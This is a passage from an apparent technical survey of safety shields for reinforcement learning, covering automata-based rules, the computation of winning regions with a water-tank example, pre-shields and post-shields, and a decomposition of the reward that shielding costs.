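# Shielding Learned Policies with Regular and Omega-Regular Rules, and What It Costs in Reward

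## Policies, rewards and rules written as automata

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that runs alongside a learned controller and blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated rule. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of a delivery drone that must never hit a building. Pre-shields give the controller a list of permitted actions before it chooses, while post-shields check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. In both cases, engineers compute the shield from the rule and a model of the environment, without reference to the reward that the controller learns to maximise, so blocking actions can reduce that reward. The size of the reduction depends on the rule, how cautious the shield is and how well the controller has adapted to it.

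### Decision processes, policies and reward

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the transition function gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is *s′*, and the reward function assigns the step a number. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

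Suppose a robot works in a depot with a fuel store, a loading bay and a corridor that joins them. The state is the robot's location, and the actions are moves to a neighbouring place. The wheels sometimes slip, so a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

A policy maps the history so far to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic one puts all the probability on a single action. In a finite MDP with fixed rewards, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Follow the STARs* that learning algorithms nevertheless tend to produce stochastic policies, because randomness helps with stability and robustness.

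There are two common ways to measure reward over a run. The discounted reward is the expected value of the sum of γᵗ·rₜ over all steps *t*, where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The average reward is the long-run expected reward per step. The choice matters for rules about the distant future because the discounted reward depends almost entirely on a finite opening stretch of the run, while rewards from the robot's first thousand steps have no direct effect on the average.

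In reinforcement learning, an agent searches for a good policy by trial and error, usually with unknown transition probabilities. It observes the state, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy. It has to explore by trying actions whose consequences are still unknown, and some of those actions may do harm.

### A rule that the current location cannot decide

Suppose a rule forbids the robot from entering the loading bay after it has picked up fuel. Assume that the robot picks up fuel whenever it enters the fuel store and never puts it down. A robot that has driven from the corridor to the bay and back may enter the bay again, but one that has driven from the corridor to the fuel store and back may not, even though both are now in the corridor. Neither a list of forbidden locations nor a table of forbidden moves for each location can express this rule.

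A finite automaton supplies the missing memory. It has finitely many states, one of them initial, and a transition function that takes the current automaton state and the next input symbol to a new automaton state. The symbols come from a labelling function, which attaches to each environment state the basic facts that hold there, such as "fuel" or "bay". Three automaton states are enough for the fuel rule:

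| Automaton state | Robot is in the corridor | Robot is in the fuel store | Robot is in the bay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q₀ (no fuel yet) | q₀ | q₁ | q₀ |
| q₁ (carrying fuel) | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₂ (rule broken) | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

A history breaks the rule exactly when it takes the automaton to q₂. Such a history is called a bad prefix, meaning a finite history whose every continuation also breaks the rule. A rule is a regular safety rule if every violation contains a bad prefix and a finite automaton recognises all the bad prefixes. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this definition.

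Many engineering rules depend on what happened earlier. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) considers traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. A truth table over the current lights can express the rule that the two roads never have green at the same time. But the rule that green never passes from one road to the other without an interval of red on both needs an automaton, because it depends on which road had green before.

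The product MDP joins the automaton to the environment. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state, and its transition probabilities are

P⊗((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the label of s′, and 0 otherwise.

Actions and rewards stay the same. For the robot, a move towards the bay from (corridor, q₀) leads to (bay, q₀) with probability 0.9. The same move from (corridor, q₁) leads to (bay, q₂) with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the wheels slip and nothing changes. A robot that starts in the corridor can reach only four of the nine pairs without breaking the rule: (corridor, q₀), (bay, q₀), (fuel store, q₁) and (corridor, q₁).

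In the product, the rule about histories becomes a rule about states, which is never to reach a pair that contains q₂. The probability of obeying the rule is one minus the probability of reaching such a pair, and Goodall and Belardinelli note that standard algorithms compute it in time polynomial in the size of the product. But the product can have as many states as the environment's state count times the automaton's.

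Memory also affects reward. A policy that depends only on the location must behave the same way in the corridor whether or not there is fuel on board. If it sometimes turns towards the fuel store and sometimes towards the bay, it will eventually carry fuel into the bay, so to obey the rule it must avoid one of the two places altogether. A policy on the product can make all its useful trips to the bay first and fetch the fuel afterwards.

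### Safety and liveness

The fuel rule requires that something bad never happens. Other rules require that something good happens, perhaps repeatedly, such as the robot returning to the loading bay. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction exact by treating a rule as a set of infinite runs. A rule is a safety rule if every run outside the set has a finite beginning after which no continuation lies in the set. It is a liveness rule if every finite history has some continuation in the set, which means that it has no bad prefixes. For example, however long the robot has stayed away from the bay, it could still go back and keep going back.

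Many rules are neither safety rules nor liveness rules. "Stay out of the bay until the foreman signs the log, and the foreman must eventually sign" combines a safety rule (no entry before the signature) with a liveness rule (the foreman eventually signs). Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule is a combination of this kind. Given a rule R, let C be the smallest safety rule that contains it, and let L contain every run except those in C but not in R. The runs in both C and L are then exactly the runs in R. If L were not a liveness rule, some finite history would have all its continuations in C but outside R. Deleting those continuations from C would leave a smaller safety rule that still contains R, which contradicts the choice of C.

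A rule's safety part can be less obvious than its wording suggests. For example, a rule might require the robot to keep returning to the bay forever and never to enter it after picking up fuel. Picking up fuel breaks neither requirement, but once the robot has done so, no continuation satisfies both. The safety part of the combined rule is therefore "never pick up fuel". A shield that enforced only the safety requirement as written would let the robot pick up fuel, making the combined rule impossible to satisfy.

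### Büchi conditions, parity conditions and temporal logic

An infinite run has no final state, so an automaton on infinite runs accepts or rejects a run according to which states recur infinitely often. A Büchi condition accepts a run if it visits a chosen set of states infinitely often. A parity condition is more general. It gives every state a whole number, called its colour, and accepts a run if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. Anand and colleagues use this convention, while other authors use the lowest colour or odd numbers. A Büchi condition is a parity condition in which the states of the chosen set have colour 2 and all others have colour 1.

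Three colours can express a conditional obligation: if the robot's battery warning comes on infinitely often, the robot must dock infinitely often. Warnings get colour 1, docking gets colour 2 and everything else gets colour 0. If docking recurs, the highest recurring colour is 2 and the run passes. If warnings recur but docking stops, the highest recurring colour is 1 and the run fails. If both stop, it is 0 and the run passes. Colours can also express safety rules. In the fuel automaton, q₂ gets colour 1 and the other states get colour 0. A run that enters q₂ never leaves, so its highest recurring colour is 1 and the run fails.

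An omega-regular rule is any rule on infinite runs that a finite automaton can express. It can require safety, liveness or both. Each such rule can be written as a parity condition on the product of the environment and a suitable automaton, though the product has more states than the environment alone.

Engineers seldom draw these automata by hand. They write formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), and software translates the formulas. LTL adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

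- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The fuel rule is G(fuel → G ¬bay), and "visit the bay infinitely often" is G F bay, meaning that at every moment a visit still lies ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a more practical example, a hot-water tank whose inflow valve wears out if it switches too often. One clause of the specification, G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.

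LTL cannot express everything that automata can. For example, no LTL formula over a single fact *p* can express "*p* holds at every second step, whatever happens in between", though an automaton with a handful of states can. Some researchers instead restrict LTL to make computation easier. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds shields from GR(1), a fragment of LTL that covers both safety and liveness and for which synthesis is tractable.

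### How firmly a policy obeys a rule

In a random environment, a policy can satisfy a rule surely, meaning on every possible run, or almost surely, meaning with probability one. Suppose the robot always heads for the bay when it is in the corridor, and always heads back when it is in the bay. The chance that its wheels slip on *n* attempts in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so it visits the bay infinitely often with probability one. The policy therefore satisfies the rule almost surely, but not surely, because the wheels could slip every time forever. To obtain sure satisfaction, Anand and colleagues treat the environment's randomness as an opponent who picks the worst outcome at each step. For almost-sure satisfaction, they leave the environment random and need to know only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are.

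For safety rules in a finite MDP, sure and almost-sure satisfaction are equivalent. A run that breaks a safety rule does so within finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability, so a policy that can break the rule does so with positive probability. The distinction matters only for rules that include a liveness requirement.

Both standards can be impossible to meet. For example, a drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves erratically. Designers can instead set a violation threshold *p*, the largest probability of breaking the rule that they accept. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting problem in the standard form, which is to maximise the expected discounted reward over all policies whose probability of violation is at most *p*.

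### Penalties, cost limits and shields

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Let *b* be the extra reward that a violation brings and *c* the penalty. If *b* is larger than *c*, the optimal policy breaks the rule. Designers who can bound *b* can set *c* high enough to prevent this, but the agent still has to break the rule during training to learn about the penalty. Alshiekh and colleagues show that penalties are not enough even when a shield is used in training. The shield can block each unsafe action and penalize the agent for choosing it, so that no violation occurs during training. However, the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid those actions, so the shield has to stay on after training ends.

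A constrained MDP leaves the reward unchanged and adds a cost function with a limit on its expected total. The agent maximises expected reward among the policies that stay under the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this enforces safety only in expectation. An expected cost of one violation per episode could mean one violation in every episode or ten violations in every tenth episode. The objection is weaker for a rule written as an automaton. If the only cost is 1, incurred on the step at which the product first enters a violating state, and costs are undiscounted, then the expected cost equals the probability of violation. This no longer holds with discounting, since with γ = 0.99 a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total cost.

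The larger difference is when the limit takes effect. The popular algorithms for constrained MDPs turn the limit into a weighted penalty and tune the weight during training (the Lagrangian approach). Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept that this often works well in practice, but it doesn't prove that the policy is safe at any particular moment. A shield acts at every step from the first, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model it uses.

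In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied a supervisor that watches the events of a machine or factory and disables some of them. They reduced its design to finding the largest controllable set of event sequences inside the legal set, so that the supervisor restricts the machine as little as possible. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, their 1989 survey, gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze, where the supervisor shuts doors so that the two never meet and can always return to their starting rooms. Bloem and colleagues introduced the word "shield" in 2015, for hardware designs too complex to verify. Their shield corrects a faulty output at once, whereas earlier enforcement methods halted the program or held its actions back in a buffer. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in 2017–18,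 for safety rules. In 2025 Anand and colleagues extended post-shields to the full class of omega-regular rules for policies that have already finished training, using strategy templates, which compactly describe many rule-obeying strategies at once.

### Splitting the loss of reward

A shielded policy may earn less than the best conceivable policy for quite different reasons, and a single figure for "lost reward" hides them. Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, discounted or average. Fix what counts as obeying the rule: surely, almost surely, or up to a threshold. Four quantities matter:

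- V_all, the best reward of any policy;
- V_rule, the best reward of any policy that obeys the rule;
- V_shield, the best reward possible under the particular shield;
- J_actual, what the actual policy earns under that shield.

"Best" here means the least upper bound, since with liveness rules there may be policies that come ever closer to a value and none that attains it. The total loss is then

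V_all − J_actual = (V_all − V_rule) + (V_rule − V_shield) + (V_shield − J_actual).

The first bracket is the constraint cost, the reward lost to the rule itself. The second is the over-blocking cost, which arises when a shield forbids more than the rule requires, for instance because engineers computed it from a cautious, simplified model of the environment. The third is the policy cost, which is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy for that shield. A learner that observes the robot's location but not the automaton's state will often lose reward this way.

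No part is negative as long as the shield enforces the rule. The argument uses a description from Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, who treat a shield as a policy transformer: a function T that turns any policy π into the policy T(π) that actually runs. Let Π be the set of all policies, Safe the set of those that obey the rule, and T(Π) the set of everything that can run under the shield. Then

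T(π) ∈ T(Π) ⊆ Safe ⊆ Π.

The best reward over a set cannot exceed the best reward over a larger set that contains it, so J_actual ≤ V_shield ≤ V_rule ≤ V_all, and all three differences are zero or more. Heck and colleagues work with the probability of reaching a bad state, but the argument holds for any rule, including liveness rules.

Only the middle inclusion, T(Π) ⊆ Safe, needs a working shield. If the shield lets violations through, the over-blocking cost can be negative, because some shielded policy may earn more than any rule-obeying one by breaking the rule. A high reward under a shield is therefore hard to interpret without the violation rate. If the shield enforces the rule and leaves every rule-obeying policy unchanged, then T(Π) and Safe are the same set, and the over-blocking cost is zero. A shield's permissiveness is the share of rule-obeying policies that it leaves unchanged.

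Suppose the best policy of any kind earns 100, the best rule-obeying policy 90 and the best policy under the shield 84, while the trained policy earns 70 with the shield on. The total loss is 30, of which the constraint accounts for 10, over-blocking for 6 and the trained policy for 14. Experimenters rarely know the first three figures and usually compare a shielded agent with an unshielded one. If the unshielded agent earns 65 because it keeps crashing, the shield seems to have raised the reward by 5. This is consistent with a total loss of 30, since the unshielded agent was 35 short of the best policy.

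## How a safety shield is computed

A shield for a regular safety rule must block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge, because close to the edge no action can prevent a fall. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore treat shielding as a game between the controller and its environment. Before training starts, an algorithm finds every position from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that keep the game in those positions.

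The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The controller has to learn to save energy, although the relation between the water level and the heater's energy consumption is unknown.

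### Turning the rule and the model into a game

The construction starts from two automata. One is the rule automaton, which for the tank has six states besides the error state. In one of the six the valve is closed and may open, and in another it is open and may close. In the other four, the valve has been open or closed for only one or two seconds and must stay as it is. Switching too early leads to the error state, and so does a water level outside the limits.

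The other automaton is the abstraction, a simplified model of the environment. For the tank it has 100 states, one for each whole litre from 0 to 99. Each second, the level can stay the same or rise by 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and stay the same or fall by 1 litre if it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities or information about the heater. It only has to include everything the real environment can do, and it may also include things that never happen. This is why a finite abstraction can stand in for an environment that has infinitely many states or that engineers know only roughly.

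The game is the product of the two automata. Six valve states and 100 levels make 600 positions, and two special positions bring the total to 602. One, the error position, stands for every violation of the rule. The other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state, stands for everything the abstraction rules out, such as a level that jumps by 50 litres in a second. The controller wins any play that reaches the paradise state. Without this convention, the environment could win by doing something physically impossible, and no shield would exist.

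In the game Alshiekh and colleagues use, the environment starts each round with an observation and the controller replies with an action. Grouping the turns so that the controller moves first gives the same game and a simpler algorithm. The controller picks an action *a* at position *g*, and the environment then picks the next position from a set T(g, a). The controller wins if the play never reaches the error position.

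### Finding the winning region

The winning region *W* is the set of positions from which the controller can win against every possible environment. The algorithm finds it by working backwards from violations:

1. For each position *g* other than the error position, let allowed(g) be the set of actions *a* for which T(g, a) does not contain the error position.
2. Put every position with an empty allowed set on a list of lost positions.
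3. Take a position *h* off the list. Wherever an action *a* in some position *g* could lead to *h*, delete *a* from allowed(g). If allowed(g) is now empty, add *g* to the list.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list is empty. The positions that still have an allowed action form *W*, and their allowed sets are the shield's table.

For the tank, this calculation is short enough to do by hand. Count the level in whole litres, with 1 to 99 as the safe levels. Only positions in which the valve cannot yet switch are ever lost:

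| Valve | Lost in step 2 | Lost in step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open for one second | 98 and 99 litres | 96 and 97 litres |
| Open for two seconds | 98 and 99 litres | none |
| Closed for one second | 1 litre | 2 litres |
| Closed for two seconds | 1 litre | none |

For example, if the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96 litres, the valve must stay open for two more seconds. The level could reach 98 litres after one of those seconds and 100 after both.

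After these nine positions the list is empty, because a valve that is free to switch always has at least one safe action left. The shield then allows a closed valve to open only at 93 litres or below, and to stay closed only at 2 litres or above. It allows an open valve to close only at 4 litres or above, and to stay open only at 97 litres or below.

The limit of 93 litres comes from the three-second commitment. If nothing flows out and the inflow is at its maximum, opening the valve adds 3 × 2 = 6 litres before it can close again. From 93 litres the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100 and overflow. Closing the valve can drain up to 3 litres before it can reopen, so closing it at 4 litres leaves at least 1, but closing it at 3 could empty the tank. When the level has fallen to 1 litre, the shield therefore opens the valve and keeps it open until the level is at least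 4. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, because at least as much water flows in as out.

The simplest program for the search sweeps through all positions repeatedly, removing the lost ones. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) notes that it stops removing positions after at most as many sweeps as there are positions. The list-based version is faster because it processes each transition into a lost position only once. It runs in O(|V| + |E|) time, where |V| is the number of positions and |E| the number of transitions. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives the same bound for safety games. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second.

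The difficulty is the size of the game. Two such tanks sharing a water supply would need about 600 × 600 = 360,000 positions, and three would need about 216 million. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states but warn that real applications may need far more.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

The same table serves both kinds of shield. In position *g*, a pre-shield offers the set allowed(g), while a post-shield turns the chosen action *a* into

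post(g, a) = a if *a* is in allowed(g), and otherwise a′,

where a′ is some fixed action in allowed(g). After each step, the shield updates its position using the action that was really executed and the new observation.

Any replacement from the allowed set is safe, but some earn more reward than others. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose between a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action that the learner currently rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. Their convergence results for shielded learning require the replacement rule to stay the same.

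Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have such versions, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. Both kinds use the same table, so they permit the same behaviours and have the same best possible reward. The amount of reward a policy loses can still differ between them, because a controller that keeps proposing forbidden actions under a post-shield receives the reward for the replacement actions.

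### Correctness and minimal interference

We can prove by induction that the shield works. Suppose the game starts in *W*. Every position in *W* has at least one allowed action, so the shield never leaves the controller without a move. Every allowed action leads only to positions in *W*, whatever the environment does, so the play stays in *W* and never reaches the error position, which lies outside it. This holds however the controller chooses among the allowed actions, so the proof covers an untrained network as well as a finished policy. But if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the play enters the paradise state and the guarantee ends.

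Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. If it blocks an action *a* after some history, then *a* could lead to a position outside *W*, from which the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps using only moves that the abstraction permits. Now consider another environment that fits the abstraction and has produced the same history, but gives every permitted move a positive probability. If the controller took *a* there, it would break the rule with positive probability whatever it did afterwards. Any shield that has to work in both environments must therefore block *a*.

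"Minimal" thus refers to all environments that fit the abstraction, so the shield may block actions that are safe in the controller's actual environment. Suppose the pump in the real tank always delivers exactly 1 litre per second. Opening the valve then adds at most 3 litres in three seconds, so opening it at 94, 95 or 96 litres would be safe. The shield still blocks this because an inflow of 2 litres per second also fits the abstraction. Any reward lost in this way is over-blocking cost, which would be zero if the abstraction contained only transitions that can really happen.

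In their earlier work on hardware shields, Bloem and colleagues measured interference by how long a correction lasts. When a faulty output makes a violation unavoidable for some future inputs, the shield may depart from the design's outputs for at most *k* steps in a row. If a second fault occurs during this recovery, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode, which still enforces the rule but no longer limits the size of its corrections.

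### Rules about numbers, speed and acceleration

The construction needs a finite list of observations and actions, but many rules compare numbers that can take infinitely many values. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extend shields to temporal logic whose basic facts are statements such as "y is at most x". In their running example, the environment chooses an integer *x* at each step and the controller replies with an integer *y*. The rule is

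G((x < 10 → X (y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)).

If the environment plays 5 and then 10, the controller's second reply must be above 9 and at most 10. If the controller proposes 11, the shield changes it to 10, the only safe value.

To compute such a shield, the method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable. It then adds a formula that records which combinations of these variables the controller can produce for each kind of input. The result is an ordinary LTL rule, and a shield exists for it exactly when one exists for the original. At runtime, a solver turns the chosen combination back into a number. It can also search for the safe number closest to the controller's proposal. For example, if the safe values are 6 to 9 and the controller proposed 4, the solver returns 6.

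Shortcuts in this translation can make the shield stricter than the rule, as can a cautious model. When *x* is 9, every integer *y* is either above 9 or at most *x*. When *x* is 0, the numbers from 1 to 9 are neither, which gives the controller a third option. Giving the controller more options never helps a hostile environment, so the translation can ignore this case without changing whether a shield exists. This saves computing time, but the resulting shield treats 0 like 9, so it overrides a reply of 2 to an *x* of 0 even though the rule allows it. Another shortcut is to compute a single winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. The shield then replaces any number that satisfies different comparisons from the ones the strategy picked, even if the number is safe.

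Rules about motion depend on more than the current position. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked, but not if it is moving fast. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) write limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as conditions on recent positions. With one position *s* recorded per time step, the speed is sₜ − sₜ₋₁ and the acceleration is sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂. A limit on the *k*-th such difference depends on *k* + 1 consecutive positions. These are still regular safety rules, since a finite automaton can store the last few positions, but the automaton can be very large.

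Cano and colleagues show that the shield needs to remember only *k* past positions, because the candidate next position completes the sequence. Their algorithm takes O(|S|ᵏ⁺¹·|A|) time for |S| positions and |A| actions. They also prove that less memory is not always enough. In their counterexample, the environment reveals one bit and the controller must repeat it after passing through *k* − 1 identical cells, but a controller that remembers fewer than *k* positions no longer has the bit by then.

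Solving the limits in order can be faster. This method first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then considers speeds only for those positions, and so on. On a grid of about 470 by 120 cells, it pruned almost 90% of the states and cut the computing time from 48 to 19 seconds. On a smaller problem where the first stages pruned nothing, it was slightly slower than the direct method. In simulations, vehicles with limits on more derivatives tended to drive more slowly and finish later, mostly because the rule itself forbids the faster routes.

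*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) extends enforcement to rules written as hybrid automata, which combine discrete states with continuously changing quantities.

### When no shield exists

If the starting position lies outside the winning region, no shield can guarantee the rule. In the tank example, a shield exists with a capacity of 8 litres but not with 7. With a capacity of 8 litres, the controller can open the valve at 1 litre, and the level reaches at most 7 before the valve can close. With a capacity of 7 litres, the same action could make the tank overflow. A closed valve could then never safely open again, so the tank might run dry, and an open valve could not safely stay open forever because the level might keep rising.

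Koenighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements in such cases, but designers first need to know which requirement or assumption is at fault. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for short demonstrations of how the environment wins. One of their examples is the rule

G((x < 2 → X (y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x)).

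The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because the controller's second reply would have to be an integer greater than 1 and less than 2. To find these moves, the method writes out the rule for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to check whether there are values of *x* for which every choice of *y* breaks the rule. If there are none, it tries more steps.

Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to the controller's replies. The method can also search for these adaptive strategies, and if no shield exists, it will find such a strategy, given enough steps and a solver that can handle the resulting formulas. But this search is much slower. On a set of industrial benchmarks, the faster version of the method checked fixed sequences of up to 100 steps in less than 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Checking adaptive strategies of only ten steps took at least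 341 seconds.

In one case study, designers wanted a shield to stop a drone from hitting obstacles in turbulent wind, but no shield could meet the specification. A fixed sequence of gusts showed that the specification allowed wind too strong for any manoeuvre to counter. An adaptive strategy for the wind showed that it could reverse direction at every step, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Designers can respond by limiting the wind in the model while keeping the rule against collisions, but the shield's guarantee then holds only when the real wind stays within those limits.

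### How much of the environment the model must cover

Shielding needs a model of the environment. This is a common objection to it, since reinforcement learning is attractive partly because it can do without one. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable, because a shield cannot block an action at the right moments without information about which states make it unsafe. But the model only has to cover what matters for safety. The tank's shield needs no information about energy use, which is the hard part of the learning problem. Koenighofer and colleagues make the same point about their delivery drone, whose safety model can leave out the temperature and the destination.

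This reply works well for the tank, where a few numbers determine what is safe. It fails if the model omits something that affects safety. Suppose the pump can in fact deliver 3 litres per second. Opening the valve at 93 litres could then raise the level to 102. The shield would also stop blocking anything as soon as the error became visible, because a rise of 3 litres in one second would move the game into the paradise state, where every action is allowed.

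Engineers can guard against such mistakes by making the abstraction more cautious. However, allowing for an inflow of up to 3 litres per second lowers the limit for opening the valve from 93 to 90 litres, which may reduce reward. Allowing for a pump that sometimes delivers nothing makes a shield impossible, because the tank could run dry even with the valve open.

The shield also needs a way to determine the current state of the model. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the submarine game *Seaquest*, where the learner saw only images of the screen. The shield got the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, which is not possible on a real machine. In the software of Pranger and Könighofer, users have to write a function that translates observations into model states, and an error in this function can undermine the guarantee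 just as an error in the model can. The software generates models automatically for a family of small grid worlds. For other environments, users have to write the model themselves, which Pranger and Könighofer describe as the main remaining requirement.

Some researchers learn the model or the shield from data, which changes the kind of guarantee they can give. Georgescu and colleagues keep a hand-written specification but state its assumptions about the environment explicitly. Their system checks these assumptions while the controller runs. When an observation contradicts one, it repairs the specification and computes a new shield. The repair uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. It may change the required guarantees as well as the assumptions, so the new shield may enforce a different rule from the one the designers wrote.

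## Theorems on reward under a strict safety shield

The water tank's shield blocks some safe actions because its abstraction is cautious. A shield is exact if its abstraction contains every transition that can happen and no others. For a rule that a policy must never break, an exact shield has an over-blocking cost of zero, so the best policy under the shield earns as much as the best policy that obeys the rule. A learner may still fail to find that policy, and a policy trained without the shield may earn nothing under it.

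### Why an exact shield has no over-blocking cost

Suppose a run starts in the winning region *W* of a finite product MDP. The exact shield allows an action if and only if it is certain to keep the run in *W*, so no shielded policy can break the rule.

Since an exact abstraction contains only real transitions, a policy that takes a blocked action breaks the rule with positive probability, whatever it does afterwards. The rule-obeying policies are therefore exactly those that never take a blocked action. The shield does not change these policies, so T(Π) equals Safe and V_shield equals V_rule.

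Heck and colleagues call the two halves of this result strong safety and strong permissiveness. Their version also covers stochastic policies. Suppose a policy chooses the bay with probability 0.5, a detour with probability 0.3 and waiting with probability 0.2. If the shield blocks the bay, it rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The result depends on the rule being strict, because for every violation threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield has both properties.

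The proof depends on which transitions are possible, but not on their probabilities. It also doesn't use the reward, so the over-blocking cost is zero for every reward function. This guarantee doesn't hold for a shield that isn't exact. Suppose the shield always blocks some action that the exact shield would allow, in a pair that a rule-obeying policy can reach. If only that action in that pair earns a reward, and the reward is 1, then V_rule is positive and V_shield is zero. For a single known task, though, a less permissive shield may be enough, because it only has to leave one of the best rule-obeying policies unchanged.

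The same argument works for average reward. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments*, showed that if the probabilities are known, finding the best controller that obeys a safety rule amounts to solving an ordinary average-reward MDP, which takes polynomial time. One of their examples is a controller that grants a shared resource to two clients, but never to both at once. In the worst case, both clients ask all the time, and any such controller must keep one of them waiting. A controller that alternates regardless of requests then does as well as one that grants requests immediately and alternates only when they conflict. Their expected rewards differ, though both obey the rule on every run.

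### Three costs in one depot

Suppose the fuel robot has fuel on board and must reach a workshop in a larger depot, where its wheels never slip. It earns 10 on arrival, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so arriving after *n* steps is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ. The shortest route takes two steps but goes through the loading bay, which the rule forbids. The shortest legal route takes five steps and crosses a yard beside the bay. An exact shield allows this route. A coarse shield, whose abstraction treats the yard as part of the bay, blocks the yard and leaves only an eight-step route around the outside.

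| Policy | Steps to the workshop | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best policy of any kind | 2 | 8.10 |
| Best policy that obeys the rule | 5 | 5.90 |
| Best policy under the coarse shield | 8 | 4.30 |
| Policy trained without a shield, run under the coarse shield | never arrives | 0 |

The policy in the last row learned the two-step route and is now fixed. At the fork in front of the bay, it proposes driving in, but the shield makes the robot wait instead. One step later, the robot is in the same place with the same fuel, so the policy proposes driving in again, and this repeats forever.

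The constraint cost is 8.10 − 5.90 = 2.20, the over-blocking cost is 5.90 − 4.30 = 1.60, and the policy cost is 4.30. Replacing the coarse shield with an exact one would eliminate the over-blocking cost, but this policy would still earn nothing because the exact shield also blocks the bay. Its policy cost would therefore rise to 5.90.

The example shows that there is no general bound on the policy cost of shielding a finished policy. If the reward for arrival were 1,000 instead of 10, the policy cost under the coarse shield would be 430. The relative loss is 100%, since the policy earns none of the reward that the shield leaves available. If every step had a reward of −1, the robot would do even worse, because waiting forever would give a discounted total of −9.

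A policy that is optimal without a shield, as this one was, can still lose all its reward once shielded. A single override can be enough, for instance if the replacement action sends the robot into a parking slot it cannot leave.

The loss in reward can be usefully bounded if the shield rarely acts. Let *p* be the probability that the shield overrides the policy at least once during a run. Until the first override, the shielded and unshielded runs are identical. The shield can therefore lower the policy's expected reward by at most *p* times the difference between the highest and lowest possible total rewards. If total rewards lie between 0 and 10 and the shield overrides the policy in one run in a hundred, expected reward falls by at most 0.1. For the robot at the fork, the bound is useless because *p* is 1.

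### Training with the shield in place

The obvious remedy is to train the policy under the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges under the shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. A pre-shield removes the blocked actions from this MDP, while a post-shield keeps them but gives each one the effect of the action that replaces it. The replacement may be chosen at random, with probabilities that depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the learner's ranking of actions, but these probabilities must not otherwise change over time.

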